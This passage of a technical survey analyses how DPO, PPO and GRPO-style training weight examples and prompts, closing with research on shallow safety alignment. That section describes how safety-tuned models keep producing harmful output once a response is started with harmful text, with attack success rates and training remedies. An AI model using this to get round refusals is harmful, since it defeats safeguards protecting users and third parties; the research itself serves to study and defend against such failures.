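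The filter mostly removed pairs of the same kind. A developer with refusal labels could remove these pairs directly, but the score could also help where there are no labels. Razin and colleagues don't claim that preference training usually has this effect, and they leave open whether filtering helps with general instruction following.

### What to add to the weights

Adding up the weights in the Llama run would have given no warning. All pairs start with the same weight, so over 70 percent of the total weight is initially on pairs in which the model should prefer one refusal to another. These weights shrink as the margins grow, which looks like successful learning.

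The missing information is the sign of each response's change and where the probability goes. The lengths and dot product of the two gradients give a first estimate of whether the chosen response will rise. For any other response z with gradient g_z, the estimated change is:

change in log π(z) = C × (g_z·g_w − g_z·g_l)

Here z could be a harmful answer to the same prompt. That answer becomes more likely if its gradient has a larger dot product with the chosen refusal's gradient than with the rejected refusal's. A large weight then makes its probability rise faster. Since the GPT-2 test showed that such estimates can be wrong over a real run, developers also need to track the chosen responses' log-probabilities and sample new answers during training. Either measurement would have revealed the problem in the refusal experiment.

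### When the rejected side helps

None of this means that developers should remove the rejected side. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) studied its role over whole training runs in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. At earlier checkpoints, they computed the gradients of the chosen and rejected sides separately and scored each against the finished model's answers to held-out prompts. A positive score means that a small step on that side would have made those answers more likely. For the full updates, the scores closely matched the actual effect of single steps in both DPO and PPO.

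In DPO training on UltraFeedback with Pythia-2.8B, the chosen side accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers on similar prompts, while the rejected side had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen side moved the model towards its final answers early in training and the rejected side pushed it away, but they later swapped roles. The rejected side also helped move Qwen3-1.7B towards its final answers late in training.

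These results limit how far squeezing can explain DPO. If squeezing dominated the whole run, the rejected side should push towards the answers most likely under the final model, but on familiar prompts it didn't. However, Wang and colleagues tuned their runs for stability, while Ren and Sutherland trained for many epochs, so squeezing may still matter when training goes on too long.

A side with a negative score also isn't necessarily harmful, because the endpoints are the answers the model ended up with, good or bad. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the rejected side early in training and, in a separate run, the chosen side late in training. Each had a negative score at the time, yet removing either lowered the win rate. They interpret the negatively scored side as a useful restraint on the other.

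PPO showed a steadier pattern with the same two base models. Updates on better-than-expected outputs moved the model towards its final answers, and updates on worse-than-expected outputs moved it away with nearly equal strength. Wang and colleagues suggest that the updates on worse-than-expected outputs keep the model exploring alternatives. The measurements are consistent with that, but a push away from the final answers doesn't show that the model found better ones.

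They then varied the balance between the two sides during training. For DPO, they gave more weight to the chosen side at first and gradually shifted it to the rejected side. This gave higher average win rates than ordinary DPO on the models they tested, over three random seeds. The schedule adds settings to tune, so part of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

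## Which prompts does reinforcement learning emphasise?

DPO gives every pair the same weight at the first step. Reinforcement learning doesn't, because the model writes its own training answers and the weights depend on how those answers score. Write r for the reward that the reward model in RLHF gives to an answer y to a prompt x. Training raises V, the average reward over all the answers the model might give. The gradient for one prompt is the average, over the model's answers, of:

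(r − V) × ∇log π(y|x)

The first factor, r − V, is the answer's advantage and acts as the example weight. Answers that score above average become more likely, and those that score below average become less likely. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model, whether the answers are all excellent or all terrible.

### When a prompt's rewards barely vary

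Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, extended this to prompts whose rewards vary only slightly. They prove that the length of a prompt's expected gradient is at most:

6Lγ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

Here L is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can be small even when the average reward is low.

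Because of the softmax, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has length at most √2, however unlikely the token. The gradient for a whole answer therefore has length at most √2 × Lγ. The objective multiplies this gradient by the advantage, whose typical size is the standard deviation of the reward. The average of these products can't exceed √2 × Lγ times that standard deviation, and this bound shrinks as the rewards become more alike.

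Supervised fine-tuning gives much more weight than reinforcement learning to prompts the model rarely answers correctly. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives the right one a probability p of 0.001. Cross-entropy gives that token a weight of 1 − p, or 0.999. Maximising the expected reward is equivalent here to minimising absolute error, which gives the token a weight of p(1 − p), or about 0.001.

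Razin and colleagues looked for prompts with little variation in reward in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many such prompts, with low rewards. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the passage instead. PPO changed the rewards of such prompts less than those of other prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the size of the change in its reward was 0.48 after PPO, but only 0.05 after supervised fine-tuning.

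Bad luck in sampling could also explain this, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from one. To rule that out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They pretrained each network on randomly chosen labels and then, for some inputs, rewarded a label that pretraining had excluded. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly.

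### Why Adam doesn't help

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient keeps the same small share of the update. If one prompt's gradient is a thousandth of another's, it is still a thousandth after rescaling. All the main experiments above used Adam.

A higher learning rate fails for the same reason. On NarrativeQA, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10 with its default settings, and higher learning rates lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.05. More random sampling and an entropy bonus didn't help either. Fine-tuning on written answers before PPO raised the reward to 0.54. Razin and colleagues then found that PPO still reached 96 percent of that reward when the fine-tuning used 40 percent of the usual steps and answers for just 1 percent of the prompts. This small amount of supervised training was enough to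 make the model's answers differ in quality, and PPO learns from those differences.

### What PPO clipping removes

PPO takes several gradient steps on the same sampled answers. To limit how far the model moves on old samples, it compares each token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. Call the ratio ρ and the advantage A. PPO maximises:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

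The clip function keeps ρ within the stated range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Differentiating the objective with respect to the token's log-probability gives a weight of ρA, but the weight is zero if the advantage is positive and the ratio has risen above 1 + ε, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below 1 − ε. Clipping therefore zeroes the weight of tokens that have already moved far enough in the intended direction, but not of tokens that have moved the wrong way.

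Because the limit applies to a ratio, rare tokens can gain little probability in one round. With ε = 0.2, a token sampled at probability 0.5 keeps its positive weight until its probability reaches 0.6, while one sampled at 0.01 keeps it only until 0.012.

At the first step on a new batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping removes nothing. Clipping can only reduce weight, so it can't restore weight to a prompt whose rewards are all alike. Razin and colleagues prove that the PPO gradient stays close to the ordinary policy gradient as long as the model hasn't changed much since sampling, so the PPO gradient vanishes when the ordinary one does.

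### Prompt weights for right and wrong answers

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often replace the reward model. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the expected reward is the pass rate p. Let g₊ be the average gradient of log π over the right answers and g₋ the average over the wrong ones. Only right answers earn a reward, so ∇p = p × g₊. Because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, the gradients of log π average to zero over all answers, so p × g₊ = −(1 − p) × g₋. Combining the two gives:

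∇p = p(1 − p) × (g₊ − g₋)

The last factor is the contrast between right and wrong answers. Four objectives now differ only in a multiplier:

- REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from 1992, follows ∇p. Subtracting the average reward makes its estimates less noisy without changing the expected gradient.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).
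- Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, leaves out the division and so follows ∇p again.
- Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning maximises log p, whose gradient is ∇p/p.

The table gives each objective's weight in both forms. The last two rows are for methods described below.

| Objective | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 | Weight on contrast | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
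| REINFORCE, Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | p(1−p) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | √(p(1−p)) | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 | 1−p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| MaxRL, 16 answers | (1−(1−p)¹⁵)/p | 10.7 | 2 | 1.05 | (1−p)(1−(1−p)¹⁵) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| DisCO | 1/(p(1−p)) | 21 | 4 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximum likelihood weights the contrast as cross-entropy does, and REINFORCE weights it as absolute error does. The trade-off between those losses over how much weight to give confident errors therefore also applies to whole prompts, with GRPO falling between maximum likelihood and REINFORCE.

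### Does GRPO neglect extreme prompts or favour them?

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *DisCO* that GRPO gives very easy and very hard questions too little weight. The Dr. GRPO paper argues that it gives them too much, and Bay and Yearick (2026) derive that bias exactly in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Both complaints follow from the same formula, but they concern different weights. The *DisCO* complaint concerns GRPO's weight on the contrast, which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls towards both ends. The Dr. GRPO complaint concerns the weight on ∇p, which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises towards both ends.

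The contrast equals the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so the two conventions differ only in which score the weight multiplies. The same choice arose earlier with image classifier losses. The gradient ∇p is the contrast multiplied by p(1 − p), a factor that shrinks it when p is near 0 or 1. GRPO's division undoes part of that shrinkage.

The contrast is the better measure of how strongly a training step pushes on a prompt, because it doesn't hide this factor. By that measure, GRPO does neglect extreme prompts. It gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 only 44 percent of the weight of one at 0.5, and Dr. GRPO gives it 19 percent. In Li and colleagues' own convention, Dr. GRPO makes the imbalance worse, although they describe it as reducing the imbalance.

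In practice, groups are small, which further reduces the weight on very easy and very hard prompts. Bay and Yearick show that when k of G answers are right, a GRPO step equals √(k(G − k))/G times the contrast between the sampled right and wrong answers. If k is 0 or G, there is nothing to compare and the step is zero. This happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 66 percent when p = 0.05 and G = 8.

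Big-Math is a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. According to the formula, 44 percent of these problems would produce a silent group on an average step with groups of eight, and 17 percent would with groups of 64. About 11 percent of the problems had either no right answers or no wrong ones in the 64 attempts, so larger groups would do little for them. DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards silent groups and samples other prompts until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but problems the model never solves still get no weight, and neither do dangerous requests it always refuses.

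The share of total weight that goes to extreme prompts also depends on how many of them there are, so easy prompts can receive a large share even if each one has a small weight. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradients while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under GRPO, prompts with pass rates of at least 0.9 received 36.4 percent of the gradient budget on GSM8K and 9.6 percent on Countdown, a number puzzle.

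### DisCO removes the weight

Li and colleagues argue that a model should learn as much as possible from a question it gets right only one time in ten, and keep learning from one it still gets wrong one time in ten. They therefore removed GRPO's factor of √(p(1 − p)), so that the contrast between right and wrong answers has a weight of 1 for every prompt that has both. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this change alone more quickly raised the share of questions the model always got right and lowered the share it always got wrong.

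The full DisCO method also drops clipping, puts a firm limit on how far each update can move the model, and concentrates on the wrong answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. Li and colleagues used about 40,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, to train two reasoning models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned. The table gives average percentage accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, using the better of DisCO's two versions for each model.

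| Model | Before | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO | DisCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.6 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 47.3 | 53.3 |
| 7 billion parameters | 51.3 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 62.7 |

DisCO's lead is large, but the weight probably accounts for only part of it. The DAPO runs didn't replace silent groups, because replacing them would have required about three times as much sampling. When Li and colleagues put clipping back into a simpler version of their method, the model's entropy collapsed and its accuracy fell. The basic version without the emphasis on likely wrong answers also did worse than the full method.

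### Larger groups and harder prompts

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, go further and favour hard prompts over easy ones. They start from the series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

If p is the pass rate, the k-th power of 1 − p is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the series in these powers, so it gives the same weight to a gain in pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 as to one from 0.50 to 0.51. The later terms matter most when successes are rare.

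MaxRL averages the gradient over the correct answers instead of over all answers. In practice, it also subtracts a baseline and skips groups with no correct answer. With N answers per prompt, its expected gradient then matches the first N − 1 terms of the series for the maximum-likelihood gradient, so group size changes the objective itself. At a pass rate of 0.01, the weight on ∇p is 14 with 16 answers and 72 with 128, compared with 100 for exact maximum likelihood.

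An ImageNet classification test compared MaxRL with exact maximum likelihood, which for this task is cross-entropy. The network got a reward when it sampled the right class. REINFORCE started with low pass rates and made almost no progress, much as absolute error had failed on CIFAR-100. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy.

Tajwar and colleagues then trained a tiny transformer on a million mazes. MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze beat GRPO with 128. MaxRL with four attempts beat 128-attempt RLOO, a low-noise version of REINFORCE. They also trained a 360-million-parameter model on the same GSM8K problems for up to 50 epochs. MaxRL learned more slowly than GRPO and RLOO at first, but they peaked after about 10 epochs and MaxRL overtook them after about 30.

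They also trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. MaxRL's accuracy was similar to or higher than GRPO's on the four main benchmarks. The gains were clearer in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, the gain was equivalent to needing 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples.

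### Training from scratch and after fine-tuning

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tests when it helps to favour hard prompts. One of its weightings, Linear-R, gives the contrast between correct and incorrect answers the maximum-likelihood weight of 1 − p, where p is the prompt's pass rate. Another, Plateau-R, uses GRPO's weight when the pass rate is above 0.5 and a constant weight of 0.5 when it is below. Unlike MaxRL, both also lower the probability of every answer in a group with no successes.

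Favouring hard prompts gave the clearest gain on number puzzles, where a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model started at 2.5 percent accuracy. All methods reached about 74 percent after 150 to 200 steps. GRPO, RLOO and a uniform weighting stayed there, while the methods that favoured hard prompts continued to about 80 percent. Three separate runs with Linear-R gave similar results. Many puzzles still had low pass rates at step 220, which explains why the weight given to them still mattered. On GSM8K, with a Llama base model that started at 1.3 percent, Plateau-R beat GRPO only slightly.

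The choice of weighting made no meaningful difference when models started out better. A fine-tuned Llama model improved from 38 percent to between 53 and 56 percent on the MATH benchmark with every weighting tested. Four weightings also performed similarly on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

Heckel and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the difference. They treat training as a continuous process and give each method the same total weight on ∇p across pass rates. Under these assumptions, GRPO's weighting reaches a target pass rate in the fewest updates. If they also count the roughly 1/p attempts needed to sample a successful answer, the best weight becomes 1/(p√(1 − p)), which favours hard prompts. However, the model treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for how training on one prompt affects performance on others.

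### Positive and negative gradient mass

A prompt's total weight hides how much of the update raises right answers and how much lowers wrong ones. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, write the update as:

m₊ × g₊ − m₋ × g₋

Suppose each right answer has a weight of a and each wrong one a weight of −b. At a pass rate of p, the positive gradient mass m₊ is then ap, and the negative gradient mass m₋ is b(1 − p). For GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, both masses equal the weight on the contrast between right and wrong answers. At a pass rate of 0.05, each mass is 0.22 for GRPO. Because there are 19 wrong answers for every right one, each right answer's weight is 19 times as large in magnitude as each wrong one's.

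To isolate the balance between right and wrong answers, Decugis and colleagues divided the weight of every wrong answer by a constant δ. With δ above 1, right answers had more mass, and the model's entropy collapsed as it kept reinforcing a few kinds of solution. With δ below 1, wrong answers had more mass and entropy rose. Lowering a sampled token's probability raises the logits of all the other tokens, as in the squeezing effect, and Adam enlarges these small increases. Giving wrong answers too much mass erased skills the model had learned in fine-tuning. Their smaller model still benefited from more negative mass than the larger one, which they attribute to the lower quality of the smaller model's right answers.

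They then kept the two masses equal and varied which prompts had the most mass, using p(1 − p)^α, which peaks at a pass rate of p = 1/(1 + α). They tested models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, peaks between 0.25 and 0.4 gave the best pass@100.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults for models to fix, Dr. GRPO raised pass rates the most overall, but it helped more on easier tasks than on harder ones. As a result, extra attempts became less useful. Decugis and colleagues measured this by how fast the failure rate falls with more attempts. The exponent of that decline was 0.39 for the base model, 0.34 after Dr. GRPO, 0.37 after MaxRL and 0.39 with a weight that peaks at one third.

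SWE-bench accuracy rose from 44 to 77 percent on tasks the model never trained on, and from 44 to 74 percent on training tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came through shared parameters rather than from each prompt's own gradient weight.

The final method, FADE, changes both settings during training. It moves the peak of the prompt weights to the current average pass rate, so an average of 0.2 gives α = 4 and an average of 0.5 gives the same prompt weights as Dr. GRPO. It also adds negative mass when entropy falls below a target. On LiveCodeBench, FADE beat Dr. GRPO and the best fixed settings at every number of attempts.

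### Why the studies disagree

The four studies recommend different prompt weightings. DisCO weights all mixed groups equally, MaxRL favours the hardest prompts that have at least one success, and FADE favours moderately hard prompts first and easier ones later. Heckel and colleagues favour hard prompts only for models that start with a low pass rate.

The stage of training explains part of this. A weight that favours hard prompts can only matter if many prompts have low pass rates without being impossible. That was true late in the puzzle runs, but almost no MATH prompts were in this range by step 90. The average pass rate can mislead, because a model that solves half its problems may have many hard prompts left or hardly any.

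But MaxRL and FADE also helped models that already had some skill, and the choice of test probably explains much of that. Heckel and colleagues measured accuracy on single attempts, whereas MaxRL's advantages on the Qwen3 models were clearest over many attempts, where solving a few more hard problems counts for more. A model can improve on that measure while its single-attempt accuracy barely changes.

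Group size affects how strongly MaxRL favours hard prompts, and MaxRL led in the maze experiments with far fewer samples than the competing methods. However, group size can't explain why Heckel and colleagues found that the weights mattered on the puzzles but not on MATH, since they used 16 answers per prompt for both.

DisCO's large gains in single-attempt accuracy look like an exception because they came from models that had already been extensively fine-tuned, but changes other than its uniform weighting seem to have produced most of its lead. Heckel and colleagues found no difference between four weightings on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, though they used different training data and no clipping. In their puzzle runs, a uniform weight like DisCO's also did no better than GRPO.

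The studies also disagree on groups with no right answer. Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL worked better when it skipped them. Heckel and colleagues found that removing them from Plateau-R made the puzzle results worse. On GSM8K, however, they had to leave these groups out for the first 50 to 100 steps because the groups would otherwise have dominated the gradient. Such a group has negative mass and no positive mass, so it may help or hurt depending on whether the model needs more entropy. This explanation is still a guess because nobody has varied the weights, group size and starting skill together.

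### The case for easier prompts

One argument against giving hard prompts more weight is that models may forget what they have learned, a worry Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise in *MCPO*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and looked at prompts for which all 16 answers were right. After one more training step, average accuracy on these prompts fell to about 95 percent. Some of this drop would occur without forgetting, because a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.95 gets 16 right answers in a row 44 percent of the time.

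The method holds the weight on the contrast at 0.5 for all pass rates between 0.5 and 1. It also penalises the model for changing its answers to prompts it always gets right. On the 2024 AIME competition, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 40.0 to 44.2 percent, the new weights alone raised it only to 40.4 percent, and the two together raised it to 44.6 percent. These results support protecting solved prompts, but give little reason to increase the weight of nearly solved ones.

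Changing a prompt can do more than changing its weight. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) selected 2,147 problems that a model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Training on them with Dr. GRPO moved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6 to 40.7 percent. They then made the model continue from the beginning of one of its rare wrong answers, cut where about half the continuations succeeded. Training on the same problems in this form, in which the model failed more often, raised accuracy to 44.5 percent.

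### Learned preference rewards

Nearly all the evidence on these weights comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles with automatic checkers. Even the vanishing-gradient experiments didn't use rewards learned from human preferences, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. The basic bound applies to RLHF with a reward model, but the formulas in p don't, because p is the pass rate and a graded reward doesn't have one.

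Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect when rewards are graded. Suppose half the answers to a prompt score 2.00 and half score 2.01. Dr. GRPO gives them advantages of about ±0.005, so the prompt has almost no effect. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, 0.005, and gives them advantages of ±1, the same as if half had scored 0 and half 1. This keeps the gradient from vanishing, but the small difference it amplifies may be noise in the reward model, much like the label on an ambiguous preference pair.

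Favouring hard prompts also relies on rare successes being real. If a checker passes 1 percent of wrong answers, about half of the apparent successes are false on a prompt that the model truly solves 1 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent on a prompt it solves half the time. When just one of 16 answers passes, its advantage is 0.9 under Dr. GRPO, 3.9 under GRPO and 15 under MaxRL, so MaxRL would reinforce a false success most strongly. Reward models make more such errors than a good mathematics checker, so there is reason for caution when using them to favour hard prompts, as there is with hard preference pairs.

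Hernandez and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a softer reward, scoring answers by their similarity to a reference text. Their method weights each answer in proportion to e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is a temperature. For right-or-wrong rewards, this comes close to MaxRL when τ is small and to REINFORCE when τ is large. Unlike GRPO, it keeps small reward differences small. With similarity rewards, it reached 71.0 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 64.0 for GRPO, and 39.7 percent on DeepMath, a harder set, compared with 38.5. With exact checkers, the gains over GRPO were 2.3 and 0.9 points.

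This is some evidence that the choice of weights matters more when rewards are unreliable, though text similarity is not a learned human preference. The theory is also less complete for graded rewards. Hernandez and colleagues prove that with three or more reward levels and a finite group, their update generally isn't the gradient of any single objective.

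## What does safety training emphasise, and what does it leave untouched?

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal may run to 100 tokens, but its first few words often determine whether the model helps. How training weights those tokens affects what the model does when a response starts badly.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-tuned models with their base models at each token position. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the two was high for the first few tokens of the response and then fell quickly towards zero. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. A base model also tends to complete a refusal when given its opening words, so tuning can produce refusals by changing little more than the opening. But if a response doesn't open with a refusal, the tuned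 model continues much as the base model would.

### The gradient vanishes once the harm is settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. The objective is λ times the expected harm of the model's own responses, plus the KL divergence from the base model. A function scores each complete response for harm, from 0 to 1. Let h be the expected harm given the tokens written so far. The gradient of the expected harm is a sum over positions, and each position contributes the average, over the text that can precede it, of:

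Cov(h, ∇log π(next token))

The second quantity is the gradient of the next token's log-probability, which statisticians call the score function. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, h doesn't vary and the covariance is zero, so positions after the harm is fixed contribute nothing to the gradient. This is the reinforcement-learning gradient from the previous section, with harm as a negative reward and the advantage computed for each token.

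A small example shows what the theorem requires. Suppose a model first either refuses a dangerous request or complies with it. If it complies, it then turns back or carries on. The response has a harm of 1 if the model complies and carries on, and 0 otherwise. With two options, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in expected harm between them, where p is the probability of the harmful option. For the second choice, the covariance is also multiplied by the probability that the model reaches it. The table gives the derivative of expected harm with respect to the logit of the harmful option.

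| Chance of complying | Chance of then turning back | Derivative at first choice | Derivative at second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

In the first row, compliance always ends in harm, so by the theorem the second choice has no gradient. In the second row, the model sometimes turns back, and training can reinforce turning back. The third row shows the same model after it has learned to refuse 99 percent of the time. It is no better at turning back, but the gradient at the second choice is 40 times smaller because the model now rarely reaches that choice during training.

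The ideal RLHF solution has the same property, so longer training wouldn't help. It multiplies the base model's probability of each response by e^(−λ × harm) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the first k tokens determine the harm, all responses that share those tokens get the same multiplier. The multiplier then cancels out of every later prediction, so the ideal model predicts the tokens after k exactly as the base model does. DPO has the same ideal solution, so this also holds for DPO if the preferences depend only on harm.

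Young's conclusion that standard alignment objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them, is too broad. The theorem applies only when the harm is settled early, and many responses that begin helpfully stop short of anything dangerous. For those cases, Young proves the weaker result that the gradient at a position is limited by how much the token there changes the expected harm. Supervised fine-tuning also falls outside the analysis, because it trains the model to copy written answers without computing their harm, so a late token in a refusal has a weight of 1 − p whether or not the harm is settled.

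In a real network, training on early tokens also changes late predictions, because all positions share the same parameters. Young calls these late changes irrelevant to safety and warns that a high KL divergence late in a response is not, by itself, evidence of deep alignment. The warning is sound, but the claim of irrelevance is weaker because it depends on a covariance that is zero by definition. Once the opening has fixed the harm at 1, nothing the model writes afterwards can count as an improvement, even if it stops and refuses.

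### Late refusal tokens are easy to predict

A second explanation does apply to supervised fine-tuning. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from language models' tendency to continue a text the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model assigns high probability to the tokens that continue it, so those later tokens have a low weight from the start of training.

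To prove this, they assume that the base model gives every late token a probability above 1 − ε. For both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the late tokens' contribution to the gradient is then at most proportional to their number times √(2ε)/(1 − ε). Under the same assumption, their contribution is smaller than this bound suggests. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has length at most √2 × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.99 this is 0.014, while their bound allows 0.14.

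Real refusals are less predictable than the proof assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful responses. In both, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. They describe this as a soft version of their assumption, and argue that a probability of about 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings mean the same thing.

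At a probability of 0.5, however, a late token still has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the first five tokens of a 100-token refusal have the maximum weight of 1 and the other 95 have a weight of 0.5. The late tokens then have 90 percent of the total weight. The gradient per token is larger at the start, but the late tokens' combined gradient is still substantial.

A better explanation may be what the late tokens teach. In ordinary refusal data, they always follow the beginning of a refusal, so they train the model to continue a refusal it has already started. No example shows a refusal after a harmful beginning, so the model gets no direct training in that situation, whatever the gradient weights are.

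DPO does train on harmful text, as the rejected side of each pair, but it pushes down least on the tokens that the model is most likely to write. The push on a token's logit scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the next token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.99, the push is 99 times weaker than if it had a probability of 0.01. DPO can also make refusals less common overall, as it did in the earlier experiment where most pairs ranked one refusal above another.

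### Training from bad beginnings

Lyu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on three kinds of refusal data, each mixed with general instruction data. The first kind had ordinary refusals, and the second, following a proposal by Qi and colleagues, had refusals that come after a harmful opening. In the third, the harmful text could appear at any point in a refusal. The training software tried 32 positions for each example and kept the one where the current model most favoured continuing the harmful text over returning to the refusal. This is a form of hard-example mining, like the object detector that trained only on the regions it handled worst.

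The table shows the percentage of test requests on which the model went on to produce a harmful response, averaged over three runs. The harmful text in these tests was the same length as in training.

| Refusals used in training | Test with harmful text at the start | Test with harmful text after a partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| After a harmful opening | 9.0 | 22.3 |
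| After harmful text at any point | 11.0 | 3.4 |

With ordinary refusal training, the model failed equally often in both tests, so having already begun to refuse gave it no protection. The other two methods both helped a great deal, and each did best in the situation used in its training. The pattern was similar on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The third method also cut the success rates of four automated attacks on the original Llama 2 model from between 0.5 and 34.5 percent to at most 2.5 percent. That comparison doesn't include the second method, so it can't show whether varying the position matters for those attacks.

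All three runs train the refusals with cross-entropy, so they have the same weight profile and differ only in the text before each refusal. After a harmful passage, the first word of a refusal has a very low probability, so its weight is close to 1. A standard loss can therefore teach a model to recover if the training data include harmful text to recover from. This is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Young's claim.

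Young proposes a remedy based on the same idea, which adds a penalty on harmful beginnings chosen by the developer. At each position, the penalty equals the probability that the model fails to start a refusal. In the ideal solution, a penalty of strength β raises the log-odds of recovery by β. With β = 5, a base model that recovers 1 percent of the time would recover 60 percent of the time, but one that recovers once in a million times would recover only about 0.015 percent of the time.

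The way the penalty weights examples may be a practical problem. The penalty is the absolute-error loss again, applied to the probability of recovering, so it gives almost no weight to examples where recovery is rare. Training would therefore start slowly in the cases where the penalty is most needed. The paper describes the best solution but not how long gradient descent takes to reach it.

### Incomplete learning

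Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, had already attributed shallow alignment to weak gradients on late tokens. They argue that these gradients are weaker because later tokens depend on longer contexts and influence fewer subsequent predictions. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that the KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on. This shows where the models differ, but position alone is a weak explanation for it, because a token with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.9 whether it comes early or late.

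Base-favoured tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the tuned model does, were counted to find where learning was incomplete. After a harmful opening, there were about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 on harmless prompts. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

The count is hard to interpret. If safety training cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 0.9 to 0.1, that opening becomes a base-favoured token, even though the training worked. Probabilities also add up to 1, so any two models that differ will each favour some tokens more than the other does. The models in this comparison also came from different Llama releases, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with safety.

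Their remedy nevertheless changed the models' behaviour. They trained each model to match an exaggerated version of itself, whose logits were 1.2 times the tuned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. They also penalised large logits on the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most in harmful contexts. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful when the response began with harmful text.

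| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1 | 16.4 |

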